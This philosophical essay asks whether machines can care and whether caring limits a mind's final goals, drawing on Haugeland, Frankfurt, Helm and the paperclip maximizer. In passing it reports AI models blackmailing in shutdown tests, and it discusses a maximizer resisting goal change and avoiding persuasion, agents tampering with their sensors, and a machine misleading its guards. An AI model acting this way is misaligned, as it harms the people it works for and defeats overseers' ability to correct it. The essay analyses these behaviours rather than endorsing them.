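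Man and colleagues describe this as the benefit of having "skin in the game", but the experiment doesn't isolate that benefit. The other networks had either a fixed learning rate or one that changed at random, so only the homeostatic network adjusted its rate according to results. They did not compare it with standard methods for adjusting learning rates. A program that tried a higher and a lower rate every hundred images, without the simulated eating, might have done just as well.

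The network is also less vulnerable than the description suggests. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the change in the learning rate depends on which digit the network identifies, even if it is wrong. If it mistakes a 7 for a 1, it can lower its rate when it should have been able to raise it, but the 7 never has an effect that the network didn't predict. The rate also doesn't have to stay within any range. The program moves it to wherever accuracy improves, and the researchers chose accuracy as the goal.

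A later machine might be able to damage itself by its mistakes, but this alone probably wouldn't make anything matter to it. If someone puts an ordinary thermostat in a plastic case that melts at forty degrees, the thermostat protects itself whenever it keeps the room cool. But its circuit does exactly what it did before, and it would be odd to think that the new case had made the temperature matter to it.

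The melting point plays no part in how the thermostat works, whereas a rabbit's hunger affects almost everything the rabbit does. It changes what smells interesting, which risks the rabbit will take and what it remembers afterwards. The abstract of *Machine wanting* describes human wants similarly, as large-scale states of the nervous system that steer smaller processes while leaving them some freedom to stray and return. It suggests that standard computers might be able to simulate this, though new hardware may work better. If mattering, at least for animals, consists in a need organising behaviour this widely, then a single number consulted every hundred images falls far short of it, but no principle prevents a machine from getting closer.

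### Hinton's mother and Balogh's child

Other researchers want machines to care about people more than about themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give AI "maternal instincts". He said that November that he could see no other way for people to coexist with a superintelligent AI that has intentions of its own. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, argues that a machine has to be a child before it can be a mother, and he built a small simulated world in which a "mother" network raises a child.

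The people in this world, at first Anna and Béla, get thirsty, and someone has to bring them water within two steps of being asked. The water may be poisoned. The child network can hand over the water, replace it, or work on its own task for a reward. Balogh fixed in advance what counts as harm. Relief and harmless events are graded 1, a missed request 0.2, and poisoning 0. The child learns to estimate, for each action, how much harm it could still avoid afterwards. A veto then removes every action that scores below one half, as long as some action scores higher.

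Suppose the water is poisoned and there are two steps left. Serving it scores 0. Doing the child's own task harms nobody immediately, but it leaves too little time to fetch clean water and serve it, so it scores 0.2. Replacing the water scores 1 and is the only action the veto allows.

A veto works better here than weighing care against reward. If the child values replacing the water at 3 and its own task at 10, and the program multiplies each value by the harm score, the task scores 10 × 0.2 = 2 and the replacement scores 3 × 1 = 3, so Anna gets her water. But if the task becomes worth 20, it scores 4, and she doesn't get it. Under the veto, she gets it however much the task is worth. Balogh proves that, under stated conditions, his safeguards preserve the child's judgements while it keeps learning. After the mother had gone, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.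 In 270 of these, the child had to speak to someone, and it never used a harmful word.

Balogh also proves that a learner will not develop care on its own if its goals and inputs have nothing to do with what happens to others. Such a learner would learn exactly the same behaviour if someone relabelled every poisoning as a kindness, so it is completely indifferent to Anna.

Balogh is careful not to claim that Anna's thirst matters to the child, and calls the disposition "instinct-like only in function". The child ranks its actions by its own values, and the veto rules some of them out, much as a speed limiter keeps a driver to seventy without making him care about pedestrians. Hinton had predicted that a caring machine would be able to switch off its care but would not want to. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep its veto. That would be the interesting result,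 because a mother who looks after her baby stays although she could walk away.

### Refusing an order

Balogh's veto is very close to what Haugeland meant when he said that a computer cannot refuse its highest-priority program. Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the moon follows a rule in a trivial sense, since it always keeps to its orbit. A computer is more interesting because it reliably carries out any rule that someone writes in the right code. People can follow rules this way too, but they can also decide not to.

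Language models often decline requests. When a model refuses to help someone write a blackmail note, the computer still carries out every instruction in the program that runs the model, so Haugeland's statement is still true of the computer. But he himself objected to Searle that the processor is not the whole system, and the same objection applies to refusal. People refuse things every day, even though each of their neurons must fire when its inputs are strong enough. So we can't infer whether a system can refuse from the fact that its processor must run its code.

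Haugeland's better argument is about conscience. He could say that a model declines certain requests because developers trained it to, so its training overrides the user's instructions. He thought that a person who refuses out of conscience is doing something different, because she can distinguish what people tell her to do from what she ought to do, and she takes responsibility for what she values.

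Where a standard came from does not determine whether someone who acts on it is merely obeying. People get most of their conscience from parents and teachers, and a soldier who will not fire on a crowd may be acting on something his grandmother taught him. Whether he is merely obeying seems to depend on whether he can apply it in a situation she never imagined, and whether he could refuse her by the same standard if she gave the order.

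Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues on biological grounds that machines never get this far. He says organisms can act on their own behalf, or refuse to act, because they make themselves and nobody told them to stay alive. An algorithm's goals, he argues, always come from outside, even when its task is as general as completing phrases. Yet nobody told the models in the shutdown tests to blackmail anyone. Jaeger could attribute that behaviour to the training people gave them, but a bacterium's behaviour comes from natural selection in much the same way, and he still considers the bacterium's goals its own.

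In *Why Computers Can't Act*, the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker (1981) argued that acting on an intention requires first-person thoughts, which computers lack. She imagines a millionaire, J. Johnson, who loses his memory and then reads about the missing J. Johnson in the newspaper. He believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. No description of a person adds up to the thought "that's me". When a computer prints "I", Baker argued, the word refers to the computer only in the way that "me" on a bottle labelled "Don't drink me" refers to the poison inside.

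If Baker was right, a model that writes "I won't do that" has not refused anything, because refusing is deciding what *I* will do. She argued that nobody could program a first-person perspective because no rules lead from third-person facts to first-person thoughts. But children don't acquire the perspective by following rules either, and developers don't give language models a list of rules for using "I", so her argument leaves open whether a system could learn the perspective. She also held that no set of observable conditions could be sufficient for having it, which makes it as hard to establish that a machine lacks the perspective as that it has one.

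Preferences seem easier to study. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of described outcomes and looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. They found that larger models had more coherent preferences, which would be surprising if the models only echoed whatever they had last read. Findings like these show that models care in the weak sense of ranking outcomes, but the paperclip maximizer also has a coherent ranking of outcomes. They don't show whether models care in Haugeland's sense.

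### How far trained values carry over

Haugeland tied caring to being an enduring whole. Someone who is honest at work but lies to all her friends hasn't made honesty part of who she is. Similarly, a model that behaved well only in situations like those it had trained on would have habits that hardly count as values.

Kutasov and colleagues tested how far such training extends. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that on one test, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that, in the experiments behind this result, training a model on examples of good behaviour reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same examples included the ethical reasoning behind the behaviour, the rate fell to 3%.

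The researchers also trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of a word) helped as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test. Training on those scenarios improved the test score but did not help on separate audits. Training on advice, however, changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself, even though the dilemmas in training had always been someone else's. This is some evidence that the model has a value it applies both when advising others and when acting itself.

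Training on test-like scenarios produced something closer to a set of habits, since the models improved only on the test. How far a trained value extends therefore seems to depend on how developers teach it. None of this makes the models the enduring wholes that Haugeland described. But it suggests that integration comes in degrees and that developers can increase it, which is a problem for the view that machines cannot have it in principle.

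### Telling caring from a good imitation

A model that learned from the great deal people have written about caring can produce the right words whether or not anything matters to it, so its statements about its own feelings are poor evidence. Heylighen adds that a model that writes that a conversation has upset it will answer the next user exactly as it would have anyway, because the conversation leaves its connections unchanged. That counts against lasting concern but does not rule out concern during the conversation, since a person with severe amnesia can care about her visitor and forget him when he leaves.

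A machine's behavior is better evidence when imitation and caring would lead to different actions. Suppose a machine looks after Anna and gets credit whenever a log shows that she has had a drink. If it could alter the log, a machine that cared about the credit would have a reason to do so, while one that cared about Anna would want to know whether she had drunk anything. The machine that cared about Anna might also notice that she hasn't asked for water all day, though its task is only to answer requests. Researchers could make copying a less likely explanation by training small models on text with every description of this sort of attentiveness removed. If a model still showed it, the model could not simply have copied it.

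They could also look inside the machine. If Anna's welfare really mattered to it, we would expect the same internal representation of her condition to influence its plans, what it keeps track of and what it tells her doctor. Disabling that representation would then disrupt all three. If each had a separate mechanism, the machine's behavior would look more like a set of learned performances.

Someone who holds that only living things can care will reject all of this, but must then answer Mitchell's question about which feature of living matter makes the difference. Haugeland faces a more serious difficulty, because a paperclip maximizer could pass all these tests with paperclips in place of Anna. It would check the trays instead of trusting the log, notice brittle wire that nobody had asked it about, and use one representation of the paperclip supply in everything it did. The tests can distinguish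 real concern from a performance, but they can't distinguish Haugeland's kind of caring from merely having a final goal. To make that distinction, we would have to see what the machine did when it had reason to doubt that paperclips were worth making.

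## What caring is, and whether it limits what can be cared about

Even if intelligence requires caring, an intelligent being might still care most about paperclips, unless caring limits what a being can care about. A condition on caring is content-neutral if it sets no such limit.

Philosophers use the word "care" in several senses, most of which have little to do with kindness. Readers who have the everyday sense in mind, in which a caring person is a kind one, may assume too quickly that a machine that really cared would be good to people.

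### Seven senses of caring

Four examples help tell the senses apart: a thermostat, a chess engine, a man who obsessively collects antique paperclips, and a bookkeeper devoted to the drug cartel that employs her.

In the weakest sense, to care is to have a goal, which means acting in whatever way brings about some state, as the thermostat does when it turns on the heating. In a second sense, to care is to have needs, as living things do. But needing something is different from caring about it in the usual sense. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2005) points out in *Taking Ourselves Seriously* that the ancient Greeks needed vitamins but could not have cared about them, because they did not know vitamins existed. The collector, by contrast, cares enormously about paperclips but would be healthy without them.

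To care about something, according to Frankfurt, is to identify with one's desire for it and to want that desire to last. A person who cares would think it a lapse to neglect the desire, and would try to revive it if it faded. Someone who idly flicks a crumb off the table wants to do it but doesn't care about it, because she wouldn't mind if the desire vanished before she acted. A father who has a sudden urge to kill his beloved son, and recoils from it, has the desire without identifying with it. Frankfurt thinks that other animals cannot step back from their impulses in this way. He still grants that an insect dodging a hand behaves intelligently, so he would not accept that every kind of intelligence requires caring.

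Helm, in *Freedom of the Heart*, objects that people can endorse a desire without caring and can care without endorsing it. Someone may want to be moved to help the victims of a distant famine, feel no resistance to that desire, and still not care about them. A father whose child has rejected him may wish he cared less, yet go on caring. Helm proposes that caring is a consistent pattern of emotions and desires focused on one thing. His main example is Martin, who decides he ought to care about his daughter's soccer games but finds them a chore. Martin will care about them once he hopes her team wins, fears a late comeback by the other team and gets angry at a biased referee. Dogs and cats can care in this sense, but they cannot concern themselves with what they care about, as people do when they feel proud or ashamed of their motives.

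For Heidegger, to care is to have one's own being at issue. Rousse (2016), in *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*, explains this with an example from the philosopher William Blattner. A professor who wants tenure no longer has that goal once she gets it, but she never finishes being a teacher, and she can always fail at it. The sixth sense of caring is the commitment to getting things right that Haugeland believed objective thought requires. The last is moral concern, giving weight to other people's interests for their sake.

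| Sense of caring | Thermostat | Chess engine | Obsessive collector | Devoted criminal | Limit on what one can care about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being steered by a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The system must be able to detect it |
| Having needs | No | No | Yes, but not for paperclips | Yes, but not for the cartel | Only what keeps the being going |
| Identifying with a desire and wanting it to last | No | No | Yes, unless he longs to stop | Yes | None in the definition |
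| A pattern of emotions focused on an object | No | No | Yes | Yes | It must be able to go well or badly |
| Heidegger's care | No | No | Yes | Yes | It must have a place in a life one can try to lead |
| Commitment to getting things right | No | No | Only if he could accept that his best piece is a fake | Yes, in her accounts | No goal excluded, but one must answer to the evidence |
| Moral concern for others | No | No | Not as a collector | Not for the cartel's victims | It must include other people's good |

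The entries for the chess engine describe ordinary engines, not every possible machine. Helm also uses chess computers as examples of systems that pursue goals without caring about them. The collector is a harder case. If he longs to stop collecting, Frankfurt would call him the victim of a compulsion. On Helm's account he may still care, like the rejected father, provided he rejoices at each find and grieves when damp gets into the cabinet.

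Of the senses of "caring", having needs and moral concern are the two that clearly limit what can be cared about. But if caring were only having needs, a collector would not care about his paperclips, which is hard to believe. If it were moral concern, Haugeland's and Dreyfus's arguments would not show that intelligence requires it. A cartel's bookkeeper can lack moral concern and still follow a story about embarrassment, notice what is relevant in a ledger and admit that she has added a column wrongly. An argument that intelligence requires caring in Heidegger's sense, and that an intelligent machine would therefore be kind, uses "caring" in two senses.

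### A man who avoids the cracks

In *The importance of what we care about* (1982), Frankfurt described a man who cares a great deal about not stepping on the cracks in the pavement. Frankfurt thought the man's mistake was to care about something that isn't worth caring about. In Frankfurt's view, though, the man is right to believe that the cracks are important to him, because he has made them important by caring about them.

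*The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) disputes part of this. It argues that caring can blind someone to what is really important to him, and that in such cases it creates no importance and only strengthens a false belief. If this has happened to the man on the pavement, the cracks were never important to him. But he still cares about them, so the objection gives no reason to think that caring limits what can be cared about.

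By 2005 Frankfurt had gone further and argued that nothing is important in itself. A thing is important only if it makes an important difference, so we can't judge a thing important unless we can already tell which differences are important. Frankfurt thought only facts about what people actually care about could stop this regress. He described love as one kind of caring and said its object could be "almost anything", including a tradition or a nonmoral ideal.

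One passage in the same lectures seems to limit what can be cared about. Hume had claimed that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Frankfurt agreed that the preference involves no logical error, but said that anyone who had it would be crazy. He called this defect volitional irrationality, a fault in the will rather than in reasoning. A person with a normal will finds some choices unthinkable and cannot bring herself to make them, whatever reasons anyone offers. A being that would destroy the world to make paperclips seems very similar to the person Hume described.

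Frankfurt traced the limits on what people can care about to the human will. People cannot help loving life, he thought, presumably because of natural selection, and they cannot be wholly indifferent to injury, isolation or endless boredom. He accepted that the will could have been different. Someone could love death or misery for its own sake without contradiction and without overlooking any fact, though other people could make no sense of such a life. When people's loves conflict this deeply, he wrote, they may have no choice but "to separate or to slug it out". A machine without our evolutionary history might have none of our limits. Frankfurt would call its will deformed from our point of view, but his account gives no reason to think that such a machine could not exist.

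Frankfurt's account of love fits a paperclip maximizer less well. He holds that what we love has no equivalent substitute, which is why a parent would not swap her child for a more talented one. The maximizer would melt down any paperclip if it could make two from the metal, so it does not love any of them. But Frankfurt also thinks people can love ideals, and the machine could love the ideal of a universe full of paperclips, much as a judge can love justice without loving any particular verdict.

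The maximizer comes close to meeting Frankfurt's general definition of caring. It wants paperclips, has no tendency to resist that desire and, if Bostrom is right, would act to keep it. Frankfurt could answer that it keeps the desire only because doing so helps it make paperclips, and that it has never reflected on the desire and accepted it as its own. But in other work that Helm discusses, Frankfurt said that being satisfied with a desire is simply having no inclination to change, and the maximizer meets this condition better than most people do. Helm complains that this makes caring too passive. Someone who thinks the maximizer obviously doesn't care has a good reason to prefer Helm's account, which says that caring also requires the right emotions.

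### A maximizer that cares

On Helm's account, the standard maximizer does not care about its goal, whatever that goal is, because it presumably has no emotions. Suppose engineers build one that has them. It dreads a shortage of wire, delights in a better bending tool and is ashamed when it wastes a spool. It thinks of itself as a maker of paperclips, and making them is a task it can always fail at and will never finish. If its emotions are real, it cares in Helm's sense, and it has at least the beginnings of care in Heidegger's.

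Helm's explanation of how people come to care also suggests that such a machine is possible. Martin can begin by imitating an interest in soccer. If he keeps this up until he responds to the games themselves, and no longer to the thought that he ought to, his interest has become real. The method does not depend on the object being soccer, so someone who spent years forcing himself to take an interest in paperclips might come to care about them too.

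Emotions require something that can go well or badly. It makes no sense to be afraid that a triangle might lose one of its three sides, but a stock of paperclips can grow, rust or burn. If the machine cared, it might also be more dangerous. *Desire homuncularism*, an essay on which systems have "real cares", suggests that an AI indifferent to its goals is more like a tool, and that one with something at stake is more likely to fight for its goals.

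Human organisations provide the best evidence that real caring can serve bad ends. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) calls caring "morally neutral" and says drug cartels care about their operations as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does. He lists several skills that caring involves, such as staking oneself on a project without a guarantee and coordinating with others through requests and promises. Cartel members do both, often at the risk of prison or death. Rousse thinks ethical care must also respect other people's autonomy and remain answerable to their claims.

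A cartel shows that caring need not be moral. It is weaker evidence that a being could care most about something as pointless as paperclips, because people join cartels for ordinary human motives such as money, status, loyalty or fear. The man who avoids the cracks is better evidence for that, though he presumably cares about many ordinary things as well.

### Resolute about what?

Heidegger's critics have long complained that he tells people to be resolute without telling them what to be resolute about. Resoluteness is his term for owning one's life instead of going along with what everyone does. Davis (2007), in *resoluteness and will*, quotes an early definition of it as "choosing to choose" a way of being oneself, but this definition does not specify which way to choose.

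In *The Political Implications of Heidegger's Existentialism* (translated by Wolin and Cox, 1988), Karl Löwith, a former student of Heidegger's, connected the complaint with Heidegger's support for the Nazis. He also recalled a student's joke about being resolved without knowing on what. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat objected that Heidegger gave reasons no proper role in the choice. *Heidegger on Freedom and Practical Judgment* (Tanzer, 2001) describes the resulting charge of "decisionism". Critics argue that if resoluteness has no content, it leads to an amoral kind of judgment with which people cannot recognise the evil of Nazism.

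They meant this as an objection to Heidegger, but if they are right, it also supports content-neutrality, because a being could then face its situation resolutely, take full ownership of its life and devote it to making paperclips.

Tanzer thinks the charge rests on a misreading, and Davis argues that "choosing to choose" must be understood alongside anxiety, conscience and facing one's own death. Other interpreters give resoluteness or authenticity more content. Kraatz (2022), in *Resoluteness as a Philosophical Method*, holds that we need resoluteness to uncover things as what they are. Henschen (2012), in *Dreyfus and Haugeland on Heidegger and Authenticity*, concludes that an authentic person must be able to use tools or language in radically new ways. Even if these readings are correct, none of them rules out a machine that cares about making paperclips. On Kraatz's reading, the machine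 would have to see wire for what it is, and on Henschen's, it would have to be able to use wire in a radically new way.

Heidegger's position is in one way even more permissive than Frankfurt's. According to Rousse, Frankfurt grounds people's deepest commitments in biology, particularly the instinct to stay alive, whereas Heidegger thinks any commitment can be revised. Rousse does attribute one strict condition to Heidegger, which is that things matter only to beings who will die. Someone with unlimited time could put everything off, so nothing would be more urgent than anything else. A machine might last for millions of years, but it would still have deadlines because its wire would rust and the stars would burn out. The condition limits which beings can care, but not what they can care about.

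A more promising limit comes from culture. Heidegger held that people find their possible ways of life in the society that raised them. Some of his interpreters think this means people choose from a stock of existing roles. Blattner disagrees in *Giving a Damn*, a collection of essays on Haugeland, but he still thinks an authentic person works out possibilities already present in the background culture. If so, a goal unconnected to any culture could not define who someone is. Paperclips are connected to a culture, though, because people already make them for a living and collect them. A machine that had learned from human writing would know about these ways of life and about the paperclip maximizer.

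### Whether caring needs company

Helm offers a different reason to think that not every mind could care in the way Haugeland required. Haugeland treated existential commitment as fundamentally individual. Helm (2017), in *Truth, Objectivity, and Emotional Caring*, argues that this cannot account for how the objective world is public and shared. In his view, people make the commitment jointly, and nobody can take responsibility for her understanding unless others can hold her responsible for it.

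They do this through emotions such as resentment, indignation, guilt and trust. If a surveyor invents a reading, the colleague who relied on it resents her, other surveyors are indignant, and she ought to feel guilty. On Helm's account, when one of these reactions is warranted, so are the others, and together they make up the commitment to getting things right. The paperclip maximizer, as usually described, works alone and is accountable to nobody, so it could not have this commitment.

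It is plausible that people learn responsibility from others, but less plausible that they need others to keep it. Suppose a surveyor is the last survivor of a plague and still measures the river's height every morning. One day she misreads the gauge in fog, notices the next morning and corrects her notebook. It seems obvious that she was wrong about the river and took responsibility for the error, though nobody was left to blame her. Helm could say that others could hold her responsible if there were any. But then a solitary machine could meet the same condition, provided it would respond properly to any criticism it received.

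In his later work on communities, Helm makes a stronger claim, that people can develop and sustain the capacity for emotions like resentment only as members of a community. If he is right, a maximizer that killed everyone would eventually lose its ability to take responsibility for its beliefs, including its beliefs about paperclips. It would therefore have a reason to maintain a community, which it could make from copies of itself. Exact copies would be poor critics because they would tend to make the same mistakes, but if they worked in different factories with different instruments, one of them could catch another inflating its count and resent it. They would hold each other responsible for getting the facts about paperclips right, and all of them could still care most about making more.

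Real communities work much the same way. Helm's examples include families, clubs, religious groups and political parties, whose members respect one another and demand that everyone follow the group's norms. The cartel's bookkeeper belongs to such a group. Her colleagues trust her figures and would be furious about a false entry, but their norms need not protect anyone outside the cartel. Helm describes a kind of hatred in which a community rejects outsiders as "beneath" membership.

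He hopes eventually to explain moral values as the values of a community of all persons. If he could also show that every responsible thinker belongs to that community, the maximizer would have obligations to the people whose atoms it wanted to use. That would be important, but it would not limit what the maximizer could care about most. The bookkeeper presumably belongs to the community already, and she still routinely violates its norms at work.

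### Love and integrity

The best case against an arbitrary final goal may be in Haugeland's late essay *Two Dogmas of Rationalism*. He attacks two assumptions he finds in rationalist thought, positivism and cognitivism. Positivism is the claim that the world consists entirely of facts, and cognitivism is the claim that the mind is only the rational intellect. He argues that these assumptions hide the importance of love, integrity and commitment, in science as well as in social and romantic life. In *Giving a Damn*, the philosopher Joseph Rouse discusses Haugeland's puzzling claim that love is the characteristic form of human understanding.

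If understanding is a form of love, a being that treats everything as raw material might still understand things, because a scientist's love for her subject does not have to be tender. Suppose a biologist has a favourite theory about where eels breed and discards the data from every tagged eel that goes somewhere else. She cares more about her theory than about the truth, and she lacks the integrity that Haugeland valued. A colleague who accepts the data wherever the eels go has that integrity, even if she also dissects eels and eats them.

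A paperclip maker could have this kind of integrity. It would have to accept unwelcome results about its wire and count its paperclips honestly. If it altered its sensors to report more paperclips than it had made, it would fail Haugeland's test and would no longer be pursuing real paperclips. The test excludes a self-deceiving mind, whatever its goal.

Integrity might require caring about the truth for its own sake. The biologist who follows the eels wants accurate data for more than the promotion it will bring her. If a mind must care about the truth in this way, it cannot have paperclips as its only final goal. This limit would exclude the pure maximizer, which values accurate beliefs only for the paperclips they bring, but not a mind that cares about the truth and cares even more about paperclips. A biologist of complete integrity might burn her only set of notes to keep her child warm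 in a blizzard. Similarly, a machine that never falsifies a measurement might still destroy its laboratory to make paperclips from the metal.

Integrity about one's evidence doesn't require honesty with everyone either. A spy may report scrupulously to her own service while lying to everyone she meets, and she certainly has thoughts about the people she deceives. If understanding required honesty with everyone, she would understand nothing. The paperclip maker could therefore mislead its guards, as long as it was honest with itself and, if Helm is right, with whoever held it responsible. But that same honesty might require it to consider any good reason to doubt that paperclips were worth making.

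## Whether a mind with existential commitment could keep one fixed goal

The paperclip maximizer, as Bostrom describes it, would have a strong incentive to keep any doubt about paperclips from changing its goal. Haugeland's responsible person, by contrast, stays free to take back a whole way of understanding things. This suggests an objection to the maximizer based on its never putting its goal at risk, rather than on paperclips being pointless. The same objection would apply to a machine devoted to curing malaria if it protected that goal in the same way.

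### Why an optimizer protects its goal

Bostrom calls this protection goal-content integrity, and it applies only to final goals. A machine whose final goal is to make paperclips will stop buying steel wire if it finds a cheaper material.

Suppose someone offers to replace the workshop machine's utility function, which counts paperclips, with one that counts grains of sand. After the change, the machine would send out the robot instead of running the press, and the expected number of paperclips would fall from 840 to 440. The machine evaluates the offer using its current function, so it refuses. In Arbital's human parallel, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he doesn't want people to die.

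Whether an agent refuses a new goal depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes a "hedonistic" agent, which evaluates each future moment by whatever function it will have at that moment. Such an agent would accept a new function that gave every outcome a score of a million. Its goal isn't fixed, but the agent is no closer to Haugeland's responsible person, because it gives up the goal to get a better score, not because it has found anything wrong with the goal.

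Bostrom also lists situations in which an agent might change its own final goals. It might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they will trust it in a deal. It might delete a part of its utility function that uses a lot of memory and will almost never matter. Neither change involves doubting the old goal. But Bostrom allows final goals that concern the agent's own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion. A machine could presumably have the final goal of pursuing whatever it had the best reasons to pursue. Such a machine would constantly question its other aims, but it would not be a paperclip maximizer.

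Some philosophers doubt Bostrom's wider claim that agents with very different goals would behave alike. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of its goals, and argues that existing accounts of "promoting" don't support Bostrom's more alarming conclusions. The paper's main example is acquiring extreme amounts of resources. Even if the criticism extends to goal protection, the workshop machine can calculate that 840 is more than 440 without a general account of promotion.

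### The conflict with Haugeland

The objection can be set out like this:

1. Thinking about objects requires existential commitment to a way of understanding them.
2. Anyone with this commitment is ready to give up that whole understanding if it fails.
3. What a mind finally wants is part of its understanding.
4. So a mind that thinks about objects is ready to give up what it finally wants.
5. A maximizer is not ready to do this.
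6. So a maximizer does not think about objects, including paperclips.

The first two premises are Haugeland's own theory. The fifth needs some care, because refusing a pill is not a sign of a closed mind. Gandhi could refuse it and still listen to someone who argued that violence is sometimes necessary. But if the maximizer predicted that a conversation would change its goal and so lead to fewer paperclips, it would have the same reason to avoid the conversation as the pill. According to Arbital, such a machine also rewrites its own code based on how many paperclips will result, never on whether its goal is justified. So the fifth premise seems true of an ideal maximizer.

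The third premise is easier to dispute. Haugeland's commitment concerns how one understands things, and a person can revise that understanding without revising what she finally wants. A physicist who gave up Newton's theory because of Mercury could still want to understand the planets and to feed her children. Similarly, a maximizer could throw out its physics and economics and still want paperclips. Arbital gives a reason for this difference between beliefs and goals. An agent unsure whether the sky is blue has a reason to check a sensor and change its mind accordingly. But a paperclip maximizer has no reason to make its desire for paperclips depend on a sensor reading, since it wouldn't expect that to lead to more of them.

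Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the world eventually gives a verdict on people's skills, equipment and institutions, and "even our sense of what is worth striving for". He didn't explain how it does this for an aim. Perhaps he meant that some aims prove impossible, as inventors of perpetual motion machines have found. Or he may have meant that someone can achieve an aim and find it wasn't worth it, like a lawyer who works for twenty years to become a judge and then can't bear judging people. A paperclip maximizer could discover that its aim was impossible, but it could be disappointed as the judge was only if something besides the number of paperclips mattered to it.

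Existential commitment requires a readiness to give up an aim, but a mind might never have to act on that readiness. Making paperclips is certainly possible, so a mind committed to making them might never find a reason to stop. It could make them for a billion years while always being prepared to give them up. Haugeland would not object to such a mind, at least on this point. But it would not be Bostrom's maximizer, which would treat the readiness to stop as a threat to production and remove it if it could.

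### A physics without paperclips

The reply that a maximizer could revise its physics and keep its goal assumes that the goal stays the same when the physics changes. But a goal stated in terms of one ontology, or model of what there is, may have no clear meaning in the next. De Blanc (2011) called this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms.

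Suppose a machine starts with a model of the world as a collection of solid objects, each with a definite edge. Its utility function counts the objects that are lengths of wire bent in a certain shape. Its experiments then lead it to a physics that contains only fields, whose values vary smoothly from place to place. Nothing in the equations marks where one object stops and the next begins. The machine can now describe the world more accurately, but its description no longer contains anything for its utility function to count.

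The machine could avoid the crisis if its goal referred only to its own sensor readings, because the possible readings stay the same whatever physics it adopts. De Blanc notes that AIXI, which seeks only reward, avoids the crisis this way. But the machine might then get the readings it wants more easily by tampering with its camera than by filling trays. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cites an argument by Ring and Orseau that agents will deliberately alter their own observations like this. A goal that refers only to readings also isn't about paperclips. A goal about paperclips has to refer to things in a model, and the machine may one day replace that model.

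De Blanc's proposal is to translate each state of the new model back into the old one. The translation, φ, is a set of probabilities. For every new state s, it specifies how strongly s corresponds to each old state t. The machine then values the new state by averaging the old utilities:

U_new(s) = Σₜ φ(t|s) U_old(t)

Suppose, for example, that three clips have lain pressed together in a tray for so long that the metal has begun to fuse where they touch. The new physics describes this state exactly, and φ matches it to the old state "three clips" with weight 0.7 and to "one clip", a single lump of bent wire, with weight 0.3. The tray is worth 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4 clips, so the machine would choose it over a tray that φ matched entirely to "two clips".

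De Blanc finds φ by looking for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's predictions. A program translates a state of the new model into the old one, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model, and the two models should predict similar sensor readings. The program searches for the translations with the smallest total mismatch, where each mismatch is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

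He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four squares, wants to stand on the rightmost one, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five squares. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each new end square to the old square at the same end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle square almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still goes to the right end, as most people would expect.

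### What the evidence leaves open

The right end was an easy goal to translate. Suppose the agent had wanted the third of its four squares instead. With the same φ, the third square of the new corridor is worth 0.496 and the fourth is worth 1, so the agent goes to the fourth. That is correct if it had wanted to be one step from the right end, but wrong if it had wanted to be two steps from the left end. Both descriptions fitted the same square in the old corridor, so the utility function, which gave that square a value of 1, did not distinguish them. The agent would need to know which description it had cared about, and there may be no fact about that. Measuring the corridor again would not help, because the agent already knows that it has five squares.

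The fused clips raise the same problem. The 0.7 measures how closely a state in one model resembles a state in another. It isn't a probability, because the machine isn't unsure about anything in the tray. Resemblance can be measured in different ways, and if another sensible measure gave 0.4, the tray would be worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8, and the machine would take the two separate clips. Evidence about the tray can't settle whether half-fused clips are the kind of thing the machine was pursuing.

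De Blanc did not think he had solved this problem. He called his method ad hoc, and it works only for models with finitely many states and becomes impractical for large ones. Jessica Taylor, who has also worked on the problem, doubts that it has a satisfactory solution. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, she argues that beliefs and values do not separate cleanly. She rejects both the view that all goals converge as intelligence increases and the strong form of orthogonality, on which an intelligent agent can have any workable goal without extra difficulty. She thinks agents' values tend to change as the agents become more intelligent, but without all becoming the same. Bostrom had described intelligence and goals as axes at right angles. Taylor's rough guess is that the angle is about 3 degrees, and one reader preferred 60, but she admits it isn't clear what the number would measure.

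Taylor argues that a smarter agent adopts more realistic models, and that this change of ontology forces its old values to be distorted to fit. She suggests that wanting paperclips is natural at roughly human intelligence and less natural above it. When a reader proposed that a general algorithm might carry any agent from one ontology to another, Taylor replied that one could try to minimize the distortion, but the choice of how to measure it seems "more of a preference than a thing rationality applies to". De Blanc's total is open to this criticism because it gives equal weight to mismatches in what actions do and in what sensors show. If another programmer doubled the weight of the sensors, the resulting machine might have a slightly different goal, though neither programmer would have made a mistake about physics.

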